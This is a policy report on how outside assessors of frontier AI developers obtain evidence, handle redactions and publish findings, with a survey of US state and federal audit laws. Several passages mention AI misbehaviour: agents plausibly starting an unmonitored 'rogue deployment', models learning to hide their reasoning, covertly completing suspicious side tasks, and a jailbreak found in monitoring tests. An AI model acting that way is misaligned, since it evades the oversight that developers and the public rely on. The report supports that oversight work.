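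Korbak was OpenAI's technical contact for METR and Redwood during the Hugging Face investigation. He said OpenAI told him it was dismissing him because of how he had communicated with METR, but gave no further details. He also said that talking to METR was his job. Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) also describes a letter from the three to OpenAI's oversight bodies. It says Balesni was working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems open to monitoring, and had removed sensitive details from materials before sharing them. Balesni believes OpenAI dismissed all three for putting safety above its near-term corporate interests.

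OpenAI disputes this. In a statement of 9 October, which Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* reproduces, it said the decisions "were not about raising safety concerns or speaking out". It said it had investigated and found a significant breach of trust beyond what the letter described, but didn't say what the breach was. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak Of Confidential Data* notes that reports didn't identify the information or the organisation that received it, and that the Journal didn't tie the dismissals to the Hugging Face work.

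Without those facts, outsiders can't judge whether the dismissals were fair. A company may reasonably dismiss someone who sends secrets to an outsider without permission, even if the outsider is a respected assessor. But if OpenAI dismissed people for normal cooperation with an assessor it had invited, that would be a serious problem for outside assessment. Either way, other employees can see that contact with an assessor may be risky, and they have little public information about the limits. According to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, the letter asked OpenAI to set out clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations. OpenAI told the Journal that it strongly agreed with the letter's recommendations.

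### Which channels can staff use?

Under its agreement with Apollo, OpenAI selects the employees with whom Apollo may discuss confidential matters, although Apollo can suggest people. The parties must keep a record of formal conversations. If someone OpenAI hasn't selected approaches Apollo, Apollo's staff must involve OpenAI before any substantive discussion. Apollo can't publish information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can say so.

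Requiring confirmation helps because one employee may be mistaken or know only part of the story. The rule about unlisted employees is more harmful. Suppose an engineer knows of an incident that OpenAI's records leave out. If she writes to Apollo, OpenAI will hear about the contact before she can explain what she saw, and may well learn who she is. Many people would say nothing, especially so soon after the dismissals. Von Arx told NPR that employees "help you find your blind spots", which an assessor can't request from a list.

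Under ISA 210, the international standard for agreeing the terms of a financial audit, management must agree to give the auditor unrestricted access to anyone in the company from whom the auditor decides it needs evidence. An AI developer could adopt the same rule for safety questions and still exclude a short list of subjects, such as customers' data or unannounced products.

Staff would also need clear written rules. These could list what any employee may discuss with an embedded assessor, what needs approval first, and who gives that approval within a day. They should also cover what happens after an honest mistake. OpenAI says it will remain "extremely forgiving" of those, but a written procedure would protect employees better than a general assurance. Employees should also have a confidential way to report bad news to the assessor or the board's safety committee without going through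 their managers. Whistleblower laws protect some disclosures, but they are a poor substitute for a channel that people can use for everyday questions.

### AEF-1

Common minimum terms would spare each assessor from negotiating alone with a much larger company. The AI Evaluator Forum's AEF-1 standard sets minimum operating conditions for outside evaluations. Transluce's six weeks in the pilot include 30 weekdays, which should meet the standard's 20-day benchmark even after subtracting the Christmas and New Year holidays.

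Transluce will use AEF-1 in its final report to document the conditions it worked under. If other assessors do the same, readers can compare conditions across assessments and more easily identify developers that routinely offer less than the minimum. But AEF-1 is voluntary, so a developer can refuse to follow it, and meeting the minimum doesn't show that an assessor had enough evidence to answer a particular question. For example, six weeks may be plenty of time to review a set of tests but far too short to reconstruct how training shaped a model.

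### What should an assessor do when a developer refuses?

Financial auditors have detailed rules for missing evidence. Under ISA 705, the international standard on modified opinions, the auditor's response depends on what is wrong and how far the effects might spread.

| Problem | Material but limited to one area | Material and pervasive |
|---|---|---|
| The evidence shows that the accounts are wrong | Qualified opinion | Adverse opinion |
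| The auditor can't get enough evidence | Qualified opinion | Disclaimer of opinion |

"Material" means important enough to influence people who rely on the accounts. An effect is "pervasive" if it reaches beyond particular items, affects a substantial part of the accounts, or is fundamental to understanding them. In a qualified opinion, the auditor says that the accounts are sound except for a stated matter, while in a disclaimer it says that it can't give an opinion.

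If management imposes a limit during the audit, ISA 705 requires the auditor to ask management to remove it. If management refuses, the auditor informs the people who oversee the company and looks for the evidence elsewhere. If that fails and the possible effects are pervasive, the auditor should withdraw where this is practicable and legal, and otherwise disclaim an opinion. Under the US standard AS 3105, the auditor should ordinarily disclaim an opinion when the client imposes significant limits on the audit.

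Under this model, Apollo could reach a separate conclusion on each of its four claims. If OpenAI shared records of internal use for every team but one, Apollo could report that it found no attempted subversion, except that it couldn't examine that team. If OpenAI shared evidence from only one stage of training, a disclaimer would be more suitable for the claim that training didn't encourage subversion, because the missing evidence might reverse the answer.

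When an auditor knows in advance that management's restrictions would lead to a disclaimer, ISA 210 bars the auditor from accepting the work unless the law requires the audit. If Nightingale's prediction about Apollo is right, an accountant in the same position would have had to decline. The rule works because companies that need audited accounts have to satisfy some auditor. But if Apollo declined, OpenAI could continue without it, and the public would learn less. An AI assessor can therefore reasonably accept limited work, as long as it says at the start which claims it may be unable to judge.

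Brundage and colleagues go further and propose an adverse inference, which would treat an unjustified refusal as evidence that the missing material is unfavourable. ISA 705 doesn't call for an adverse opinion on that basis, but auditing standards list denied access to records or people as a possible sign of fraud, which can lead an auditor to investigate further.

How much a refusal reveals depends on how often the developer withholds harmless material. Suppose an assessor thinks there is a 20% chance that a file is damaging. It also thinks that the developer would withhold 90% of damaging files and 30% of harmless ones. The chance that a withheld file is damaging is then:

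(0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.3) ≈ 43%

If the developer withheld only 5% of harmless files, the figure would be about 82%. If it withheld every file of that type, assessors would learn nothing from the refusal and the figure would stay at 20%. A developer could therefore avoid suspicion by refusing whole categories of evidence. Assessors can discourage this by declining to give a conclusion on any claim that depends on a category they couldn't see. An adverse inference is better suited to a selective refusal, such as supplying the incident reports for every month but one.

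Some refusals are justified. A developer may have no right to share its customers' private conversations, another company's secrets or information that a government has classified. It can also decline requests unrelated to the agreed questions.

Technical infeasibility is probably the easiest to test of the three grounds in Apollo's agreement, because an engineer can explain what is missing and how long it would take to produce. Security risks deserve more weight when the assessor wants to take material away than when it will read the material on the developer's devices. Intellectual property is the easiest ground to abuse, because almost anything about how a company trains a model could qualify. If Apollo and OpenAI disagreed about such a file, a lawyer or engineer both trusted could read it and tell Apollo only whether it was relevant to one of the four claims.

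## How can findings be published when the evidence is secret?

An assessor who has read a developer's confidential files still has to agree with the developer on how much to publish, and the developer usually has more bargaining power. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* cites a contract that can bar assessors from publishing confidential information without the company's consent. A person with knowledge of past dealings told Reuters that companies' crucial trade secrets can overlap with the information needed to judge a model's risk, which leads to arguments and redactions.

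### Reasons for withholding evidence

Most of the good reasons to keep material out of a public report eventually stop applying. An assessor who records the reason for each omission can also say when someone should review it.

| Material | When the reason ends | What the assessor can publish meanwhile |
|---|---|---|
| Trade secrets, such as training methods | Gradually, as competitors find the same methods or the developer abandons them | The type of information removed, and whether it affects the conclusion |
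| Personal data, such as customer records in a transcript | Rarely, unless the person agrees to publication | The passage without names or identifying details |
| Security weaknesses | When the developer has fixed them and someone has checked the fix | How many there are, how serious they are, and a date for the details |
| Instructions useful for biological weapons | Not in the foreseeable future | How the assessor built and checked the test |
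| Instructions useful for cyberattacks | When the targets are patched, although general techniques stay useful for longer | What the model achieved, without the steps |
| Unseen test questions | When the assessor retires the test | A description and a few sample questions |
| Embarrassing results | Embarrassment is never a valid reason | The results |

ISED recommends publishing as much as possible by default, except for dangerous test data, attack techniques and questions that might end up in a model's training data. It suggests that evaluators describe how they created and validated a dangerous dataset, perhaps with invented examples, instead of publishing the data.

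Developers sometimes give the wrong reason for a redaction. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) examines five redactions in Anthropic's argument that its model Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to contribute to a catastrophe by acting against people's intentions. Anthropic had labelled four of them as protecting intellectual property, but METR found that one of the four was commercially sensitive without containing any. METR also thought that the label on the fifth, "public safety", should have mentioned operational security. The reason given affects how long the text should stay redacted. For example, details of a monitoring system may stop being sensitive when the company replaces the system, whereas a public safety reason could apply indefinitely.

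A whole report can be kept secret to avoid embarrassment. In October 2024, about 40 researchers spent two days attacking AI systems in an exercise organised by NIST and the company Humane Intelligence, and found 139 new ways around safeguards. According to The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps*, people familiar with the matter said the report was never published because of a wish to avoid conflict with the incoming Trump administration. Some of the methods may have been too dangerous to publish, but that would have justified removing only those passages.

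A company is unlikely to admit that it wants a detail removed from a report because it is embarrassing, so an assessor can ask whether the company would have removed the same kind of detail if it had been flattering. For example, a company that advertises its high scores on a safety test can't plausibly call a low score on the same test a trade secret.

### Forms of disclosure

| Form | What a reader can check | What a reader can't check |
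|---|---|---|
| Full report to the board and a regulator | Board members and officials can compare each conclusion with the evidence quoted for it | The public can't check anything |
| Redacted report | The reasoning in the remaining text, and the position of each gap if the report marks it | Whether the missing text supports the conclusion |
| Public summary with an auditor's statement that it is fair | Who vouches for the summary and what they examined | Individual findings, or the choice of what to leave out |
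| Paraphrase in place of quotation | What the assessor thinks a passage means | The original tone, and whether the passage could mean something else |
| Delayed release | Everything, once the delay ends | The findings during the delay, when people may already be using the model |

These forms work best together. Brundage and colleagues want boards, executives and in some cases regulators to get the full report, while other people get a summary or a redacted version. The public depends on someone who has read both versions to confirm that they agree. Accountants already do this for summaries of company accounts. An AI assessor should state that the summary omits no finding that would change a reader's view of the result, which is a stronger promise than saying that everything in it is true.

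When METR and Redwood tested OpenAI's monitoring system in summer 2026, they gave OpenAI a 61-page report but agreed to publish only a broad summary, according to The Straits Times. OpenAI could redact sensitive information from the summary, and the assessors could not independently disclose that it had done so. Readers can't check the findings or tell whether anything was redacted. METR and Redwood said they expected future evaluations to be more transparent.

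The assessors had found several security weaknesses, so some secrecy was reasonable at first. OpenAI later said it had patched those that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood hadn't verified this. If publication is delayed until a weakness is fixed, someone other than the developer has to check the fix, because otherwise the developer decides when the delay ends. A similar problem arose when AISI tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and found a universal jailbreak after six hours of expert work. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that OpenAI said it had dealt with the jailbreak, but AISI was unable to verify the final version of the safeguards.

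A fixed date avoids most of this difficulty if the developer must give a specific reason for any extension. The assessor can also publish a separate commitment to each passage on the first day. It can then release a single passage later and show that nobody rewrote it during the delay.

### What does a redaction statement tell the reader?

A redaction summary statement is a short notice in which the assessor says whether the missing material matters. In the Hugging Face report, METR used one together with notes in the text. According to one note, OpenAI removed some context about how it had trained and used its internal model, citing intellectual property. METR also replaced part of one agent's name with "[big]". METR and OpenAI tried to agree on wording for each gap. In the statement at the top, METR says whether OpenAI removed anything important that they couldn't agree how to describe.

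This makes it possible to warn readers about a gap without revealing what was left out. If OpenAI had removed an important finding and rejected every description of it, the statement could have said that important information was missing. Readers would have known to trust the conclusion less while learning almost nothing about OpenAI's secrets.

A warning about redactions works only if the developer can't redact it too, so the parties have to agree on it before the work starts. OpenAI told Reuters in October 2026 that evaluators can disclose whether it has made major redactions. The terms of that summer's monitoring test had not allowed this. Apollo's agreement with OpenAI goes further by letting Apollo explain how redactions affect its conclusions and readers' ability to assess them, according to the announcement quoted by thezvi. As with access, OpenAI can't request a redaction simply because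 a finding is unfavourable.

An assessor's statement that nothing important is missing depends on the assessor's view of what is important, so it is more useful with a list of what the developer removed. After METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5, METR staff member Sato listed the redactions: details of a checklist OpenAI had completed, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and context about an interim report. He said none of them affected METR's conclusions. The missing extracts might still matter to someone studying a different question, such as how openly the model reasons about being tested.

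Redaction statements also don't cover evidence that never entered the draft, so a report with no redactions can depend on more secret evidence than a report with several. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) contains no redactions, and METR found none to assess in that part of Anthropic's report. But Anthropic's argument relied heavily on unpublished tests, monitoring and a staff survey, and METR did not review whether Anthropic was right to leave these out.

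A better statement would cover both kinds of gap. For the invented Heron 3 test, it might read: "The developer removed two passages to protect trade secrets, but neither affects our conclusion. We also relied on an internal document that we can't describe. Without it, our confidence would be moderate instead of high."

### METR's 2025 review and 2026 Frontier Risk Report

In October 2025 Anthropic published its first report on sabotage risk, together with an internal review and a review by METR. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) concluded that the risk from the company's models was very low but not fully negligible. METR had received a draft on 20 August that marked the proposed redactions and supplied replacement text. Anthropic asked METR to comment publicly on both the redactions and the argument.

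METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) assesses Anthropic's redactions on four points: their scope, whether Anthropic's stated reasons were justified, whether they fairly balanced the company's interests against the public's, and whether they were material to METR's disagreements with the report. METR thought the redactions were justified on balance. It also confirmed that Anthropic had marked each one where it occurred, which gives readers some assurance that the rest of the text is complete.

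METR wrote the Frontier Risk Report itself after examining Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Neal & Leroy, the law firm that advised METR on the agreements, says the public report is more than 300 pages long.

| | 2025 review | 2026 Frontier Risk Report |
|---|---|---|
| Who made the main argument | Anthropic | METR |
| Who could remove material | Anthropic could redact its own report, and it reviewed METR's text before publication | Each company had to approve disclosure of its non-public evidence, but had no editorial control |
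| What the public didn't get | Details of data filtering, training, differences between models, and internal research; Anthropic's answers to METR's checklist | The private report METR wrote for each company; which company some of the evidence came from |
| How the parties handled disagreements | METR asked for a summary of the most important missing evidence, and Anthropic added a description | Each company decided whether METR could disclose its evidence; METR decided what to conclude |

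METR asked for that summary because the missing evidence supported the claim that Opus 4 was not dramatically more capable than an earlier model. In the final version, Anthropic disclosed that it had given METR an estimate of the increase in effective compute used to train Opus 4, but did not disclose the estimate itself. METR accepted this. The only redacted information METR considered material to its assessment was this estimate and some details of how Opus 4.1 differed from Opus 4.

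Over several drafts, METR's objections fell from six significant and 17 minor to three significant and nine minor. Some of the final objections were new. Anthropic reviewed METR's text and made no changes, and METR says the review did not affect its conclusions or tone.

METR announced that participants in the Frontier Risk Report could approve what evidence it disclosed but had no editorial control. This arrangement appears to have worked, because the main finding was unwelcome. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), agents inside AI companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents running without human knowledge. However, the finding covered four companies together, which is easier for each company to accept than a negative finding about it alone.

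Leaving out companies' names made it easier for them to share evidence, but it also made the report less useful to someone choosing between them. If one company had much weaker monitoring than the other three, customers wouldn't know which one to avoid, and the others would get no credit for doing better. The company itself could learn of the problem from its private report. The 2025 review names the company, but it mostly addresses questions that the company chose to raise.

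### Can a trusted assessor stand in for the evidence?

Both exercises assume that an assessor can turn private evidence into a conclusion the public can use. Buck Shlegeris of Redwood calls this "evidence-laundering", though he says he doesn't mean it as a criticism. He uses the term for drawing a conclusion from facts that the report doesn't state, as in "based on private facts, things look ok", but not for stating a fact that readers can't check themselves. Readers can dispute what a fact implies only if they know what the fact is.

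The assessor has to be competent, independent, able to see enough of the evidence, and free to publish bad news. A simple calculation shows what happens when one of these conditions fails. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 20% chance that a developer's safety claim is false. A good assessor endorses 90% of true claims and 5% of false ones. After an endorsement, the chance that the claim is false is:

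(0.2 × 0.05) / (0.2 × 0.05 + 0.8 × 0.9) ≈ 1.4%

A less competent assessor that endorsed half of all false claims would leave the chance that an endorsed claim is false at about 12%. Poor access could have a similar effect, because even an excellent assessor can't find a problem in a file that the developer has hidden. An assessor so dependent on the developer that it endorsed everything would leave the chance at 20%, the same as before the assessment.

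If the developer blocks every unfavourable report but can't influence the assessor's judgement, the endorsements that do appear are as reliable as before, but readers can't tell what the absence of a report means. For readers who know that a review took place and no endorsement followed, the chance that the claim is false rises from 20% to about 70%, while readers who never heard about the review will still think it is 20%. A missing report can also just be late, so the agreement should set a publication date.

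Anthropic could veto publication of METR's spring 2026 review of the risks from automated research, but it allowed METR to say publicly throughout that the review was under way. A veto would therefore have risked public criticism of Anthropic. METR wants to replace the veto with a right to redact sensitive information, because assessors have a reason to soften a harsh report if they know it might be blocked.

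METR did publish unfavorable findings in this case. Anthropic had argued, mainly from a survey of 16 employees, that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. The survey asked whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, and the lowest answer available was "<50% chance". Five employees initially gave higher answers. Anthropic followed up with them, then reported that none of the 16 believed the model met the threshold. METR learned in private correspondence that one of the five had never directly answered the question. It called the evidence in Anthropic's report inadequate, and agreed that the risk was very low only because of evidence from outside the report, such as its own tests and months of public use.

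METR also disclosed the limits of its expertise. Anthropic treated AI research as an early warning for other fields, assuming that a model would automate AI research first. METR thought this was probably right but did not investigate it deeply, because it lacked expertise in areas such as biological weapons and cybersecurity. Its agreement about those fields is therefore weaker evidence than its criticism of the survey.

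Access was the weakest condition in the 2025 review. METR could not directly verify Anthropic's computing estimates, which were among the few redacted facts that mattered to its conclusion, so readers had to rely on METR, which was itself relying on Anthropic. METR also asked to interview employees who hadn't seen the company's checklist answers. Anthropic invited volunteers, but METR had interviewed only one by the time it published. METR said in a statement that it had taken many claims on good faith and that its practices "would not be robust to a developer trying to game the review", but it still called the review a significant step forward.

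Even so, METR's questions led Anthropic to revise parts of its report. Anthropic first told METR that it had put negligible pressure on Opus 4's written reasoning during training. Such pressure can teach a model to hide what it is thinking. METR asked for details, which an outsider who saw only the published report would have had no reason to do. Anthropic then investigated and found that the pressure might not have been negligible.

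Independence is harder to judge from a document. Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the evaluation company Humane Intelligence, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost". A reader of Shlegeris's post compared evaluators to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron and couldn't afford to lose it as a client. Shlegeris shared the concern but replied that Redwood doesn't depend much on official relationships with developers. Assessors with other work and funding can more easily publish a harsh report, though they may also get less access.

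### The dispute over editorial control

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI similarly promised "editorial independence" days later. But on 5 October both companies were still seeking strict control over publications, two people familiar with the negotiations told Reuters. By 8 October, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators appeared to have progressed.

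Anthropic disputed that this described all of its discussions. It said that evaluators it had worked with before would control their methods, conclusions and publications, but it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports by new evaluators while the two sides got used to working together. This is understandable, since a new evaluator is more likely to reveal a secret by mistake. But readers also know least about new evaluators, so requiring the developer's approval damages trust most in these cases. A right to redact specific secrets would protect Anthropic without giving it control over the conclusions.

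OpenAI said it wasn't seeking to approve the full text of reports. More than 200 researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, signed a public letter in which evaluators asked for independent control of findings, broad access and protection from retaliation.

### How much should assessors publish?

The main argument for publishing more is that outsiders can find mistakes the assessor missed. Anyone with a basic knowledge of surveys could have noticed that "<50% chance" covers everything from almost impossible to nearly even odds. METR noticed because Anthropic had sent it the questions privately, and they contained little that could help a competitor.

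Private corrections can also leave the public with an incorrect result. Anthropic had reported how well Opus 4.6 could carry out suspicious side tasks without attracting attention. It later told METR privately that the experiments had methodological problems and that the model probably performed worse than reported. This made METR slightly less worried about the model but slightly more inclined to expect errors in Anthropic's other experiments. Readers could account for the problem only because METR mentioned it in its review.

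OpenAI has also argued for openness, saying in a passage quoted by ITPro that public reporting could show people more clearly how companies evaluate and manage risks.

Brundage and colleagues defend some secrecy on the grounds that many details are legitimately confidential and take expertise to interpret. The need for expertise is a weak reason to keep details from everyone, because experts also exist outside the assessor's team. Confidentiality is a better reason, particularly for training methods, since a company that publishes them helps its rivals and gets nothing in return. This disadvantage would be much smaller if every developer had to publish the same information.

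Restraint may also lead to more disclosure in the long run. While access is voluntary, developers that expect to lose secrets or be humiliated may stop inviting assessors, and the public would then learn less. Giving secretive companies bad ratings can also backfire. AI Lab Watch, which rates AI companies' safety practices, at first gave Google a poor security score because Google disclosed little about its security. Shlegeris says this led some Google DeepMind staff to consider the ratings less credible. A public rating of "not enough information" would have been more accurate.

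Assessors can avoid much of the conflict between publication and secrecy by treating methods and evidence differently. They can usually publish survey questions, sample sizes, error rates and the reasons for excluding data without revealing how to build or misuse a model. For raw reasoning and training details, they need to decide passage by passage what to publish.

### Who should settle disputes over redactions?

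METR's reviews of Anthropic already include a mild form of arbitration, in which the assessor says publicly whether it agrees with the redactions but can't overrule them. In March 2026, METR said that disclosing any of the five redacted passages would have some downside for Anthropic without significantly improving public understanding. But it thought Anthropic could have published some of the information in one of them with little downside.

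An arbitrator could resolve disputes over redactions. The developer and the assessor would choose someone before the work started, perhaps a retired judge with a technical adviser, who could read the full disputed passage under a confidentiality agreement. The developer would have to name one of the accepted reasons for redaction and explain what harm publication would cause. The arbitrator could then order publication, approve a summary or allow the redaction until a certain date. A deadline of a week or two would stop the developer from using the process to delay the report.

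Final-offer arbitration, which baseball uses to settle some salary disputes, might work well for disputes over redactions. Each side submits the version of the passage it wants published, and the arbitrator must pick one unchanged. A developer that blacked out a whole page to hide one number would probably lose to an assessor who removed only the number. An assessor who insisted on printing the number would also risk losing, so both sides have a reason to propose something moderate. The method is unsuitable for dangerous biological information, where picking the wrong version could do lasting harm.

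Arbitration determines what the public sees, but it doesn't check whether the assessor interpreted the hidden evidence correctly. A second assessor can check this by reading part of the unredacted file. Suppose the developer limits direct quotations, so the report paraphrases 70 secret passages, and seven of the paraphrases are misleading. A second assessor who compares 20 random paraphrases with the originals has about a 92% chance of finding at least one of the seven, provided it can recognise a misleading paraphrase. It could then publish the share of sampled paraphrases that were misleading without quoting any of the passages.

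Assessors can also share findings with each other. During the 2025 review, Anthropic allowed METR to ask Apollo what it had seen when testing an early version of Opus 4. When assessors reach different results, readers learn something that neither report shows on its own. Apollo Research's *Scheming research* records that Apollo declined to give any formal assessment of Opus 4.6 in February 2026. In March, METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk from that model was very low, but said it would have been less confident if the model hadn't already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. The two positions are compatible, but together they suggest that tests before release had left a lot of uncertainty.

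Brundage and colleagues propose a permanent "auditor of auditors", modelled on the PCAOB, that could hold assessors to account and revoke their accreditation. If it could also open assessors' files without the developer's permission, developers would find it harder to choose a sympathetic reviewer. Until such a body exists, an agreement could name a second assessor in advance and let it work on the developer's premises, so that nobody has to copy the evidence again. The second assessor should also be able to request new material from the developer, because otherwise it would miss anything the developer withheld from the first.

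## What does the law require about records, confidentiality and disclosure?

A statute can bind every large developer, including those that have not signed a contract. Three US states and the EU have passed laws on what AI companies must write down, publish and show to outsiders. Most of these rules cover documents but not the evidence behind them. A company may have to keep the unredacted text of a safety report for years but still be free to delete the transcripts it based the report on.

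### California's SB 53

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), in force since January 2026, covers developers that train a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. Its main duties apply to large developers, meaning those that also had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. They must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, such as a cyberattack by a model that kills more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. With each new model, they must publish summaries of their risk assessments and report to what extent outside evaluators took part, though the law doesn't require them to hire any.

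A developer may redact these documents where necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law, so it can't lawfully remove a finding just because it is embarrassing. It must describe and justify each redaction, as far as it can without revealing the secret, and keep the unredacted information for five years. The five-year rule applies only to text removed from a published document, so it doesn't cover a transcript that never appeared in one. No official has a routine right under this law to read the unredacted text.

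Large developers send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. Developers must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The public can't obtain these summaries or reports under the state's public records law.

The definition of an incident is narrow. Losing control of a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. The Hugging Face attack injured nobody, so it would probably count only if the agents had deceived OpenAI to get around its controls, in a way that showed a materially increased catastrophic risk.

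SB 53 also protects whistleblowers, but only if they are employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. They may report a violation of the law, or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, to the state Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager or a colleague with power to investigate. If an employee shows that a report contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. A court can order temporary relief while the case continues and make a losing company pay the employee's legal fees. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and give monthly updates to anyone who makes a report through it.

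Outside assessors aren't on the list of people an employee may report to. An engineer who tells an assessor about an incident missing from the company's records therefore gets no clear protection from this section, though she would be protected if she told the Attorney General and met the other conditions. The section doesn't protect assessors either, because they aren't the developer's employees. California's general whistleblower law still applies to other staff.

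### New York's RAISE Act

New York nearly had the first audit requirement. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) describes the version of the RAISE Act that Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025. That version would have required large developers to have an independent audit every year, keep the auditor's summary report for the life of the model plus five years, and make unredacted safety protocols available to state officials.

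On 27 March 2026, Hochul signed changes to the RAISE Act that she had already agreed with the legislature. The changes bring the law into line with California's, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* notes that the final version includes neither audit requirements nor whistleblower protections.

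The amended text, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, takes effect on 1 January 2027. Its redaction rule is almost identical to California's, including the five-year retention period. Developers must report an incident within 72 hours to a new office in the Department of Financial Services, and the reports are exempt from public records requests. The office can consider further reporting and publication requirements, including for information after an incident. It could use this power to learn more about what went wrong, but the text doesn't mention requiring developers to preserve logs.

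Employees in New York can still rely on the state's general whistleblower law, section 740 of the Labor Law. It covers former employees and some individual contractors, so in that respect it is broader than SB 53.

### Illinois's annual audits

Illinois is the first state to require AI developers to hire an outside auditor (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires large developers to retain one every year from 1 January 2028. A company that becomes a large developer after that date has 90 days to retain one.

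The auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the section of the law on frameworks, transparency reports, misleading statements and redactions. The audit doesn't have to establish whether the framework is good, so a company could pass by following a weak one. The auditor can also check whether the law allowed each redaction, which the public can't do. The developer must provide unredacted versions of everything it published under the act, along with all other materials reasonably necessary for the audit.

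The developer may also require the auditor to work on its premises, and may restrict note-taking, copying and the removal of materials. This conflicts with the requirement that audits follow generally accepted auditing standards, under which auditors normally keep working papers. The act has no provision for resolving the conflict. An auditor whose client banned all notes would have little to support the result it signed if someone later challenged it. A sensible compromise would be for the developer to keep the records and the auditor to hold a hash of them, as described earlier.

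The auditor's report must state whether the developer substantially complied, describe any material deviations and assess its internal controls. It must also name the people who did the audit, disclose their conflicts of interest and explain their methods and the nature of the information they reviewed. It doesn't have to list what the developer refused to show them, though a careful auditor could include that in the explanation of methods.

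Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a high-level summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the Attorney General and the state's emergency management agency. The developer may redact the report even if these officials ask for it. But the act exempts unredacted reports and auditors' working papers from public records requests if officials obtain them, which suggests that its drafters expected officials to obtain them sometimes.

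The developer must keep the unredacted report "for as long as a frontier model is deployed plus 5 years". If "a frontier model" means the audited model, a company that withdrew that model in 2031 could delete the report in 2036. If it means any frontier model, a company that always has one deployed could never delete the report. The act doesn't require the auditor to keep anything.

The act gives auditors some independence. A developer can't make an auditor's pay depend on the result, and neither side may have a financial interest in the other. But the act doesn't define "financial interest", so it is unclear whether the term covers a joint business like Anthropic's with Accenture. It also doesn't protect a critical auditor from a lawsuit or stop the developer from replacing them the following year.

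Illinois's whistleblower section closely follows California's and adds the emergency management agency to those who may receive reports. But it lacks California's special rules on legal fees, burden of proof and temporary relief. The public records exemption also seems to contain a drafting mistake. It covers employee reports "made under Section 30", but the whistleblower protections are in Section 20, and Section 30 has nothing to do with reports. A court might treat this as an obvious slip, but the legislature could easily fix it before an employee's confidentiality depends on a court's reading.

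### California's rules for auditors

California regulates AI auditors but does not require developers to use them. Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws, AB 1405 and SB 813, on 9 September 2026. According to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*, anyone who audits an AI company's compliance with state law must register from 2029 and keep all audit reports and supporting documentation for at least ten years. An executive order on 18 September made some of the laws' deadlines about a year earlier.

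The ten-year rule is much closer to what a later reviewer needs than the state's five-year rule for redacted text, because it covers the material supporting a conclusion. How much it preserves will depend on the auditor's access. An auditor that wasn't allowed to copy anything will have only its own notes to keep, or nothing.

AB 1405's independence rule is also broader than Illinois's. Auditors must decline work if a financial, business, employment or other interest would reasonably be expected to impair their objectivity. They can't evaluate their own earlier work or assign anyone who, in the previous 12 months, had material responsibility at the company for the subject of the audit.

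### The federal FRONTIER Act

If passed, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would replace much of this state law. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the bill with four colleagues on 23 July. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) shows no action after the House referred it to two committees that day. In September, Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and said a combined AI bill could be ready for a floor vote in December, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026). If Congress doesn't pass the FRONTIER Act before the current term ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

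The bill has two kinds of outside review. One is an annual compliance audit, which would be required of developers that spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years and had revenue above $50 million. The wording mostly copies Illinois's, including the power to restrict notes, but gives auditors access to staff and systems as well as documents.

Developers that spent at least $10 billion and had revenue above $5 billion would also need continuing assessment by a licensed "independent verification organisation". This verifier would judge whether the developer's safeguards were adequate, which is much harder than judging whether the developer had followed its own framework. The verifier would report at least every six months.

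The rules for verifiers would address several problems that voluntary assessments have run into:

| Problem | What the bill would require |
|---|---|
| Developers cite security to limit access | Security rules must be reasonable and narrowly tailored |
| Readers don't learn what the assessor couldn't see | The report must describe any material limit on scope, access or information |
| Developers can press for changes before anyone else reads a report | The verifier sends it to the government and the developer at the same time |
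| Findings go out of date | The verifier must report within seven days of determining that an earlier favourable finding no longer holds |
| Nobody can check the work later | The developer and the verifier each keep the unredacted report and supporting materials for at least five years |
| Officials see only redacted text | The Commerce Department's new under secretary for AI security and the Attorney General can get the full report and supporting materials |

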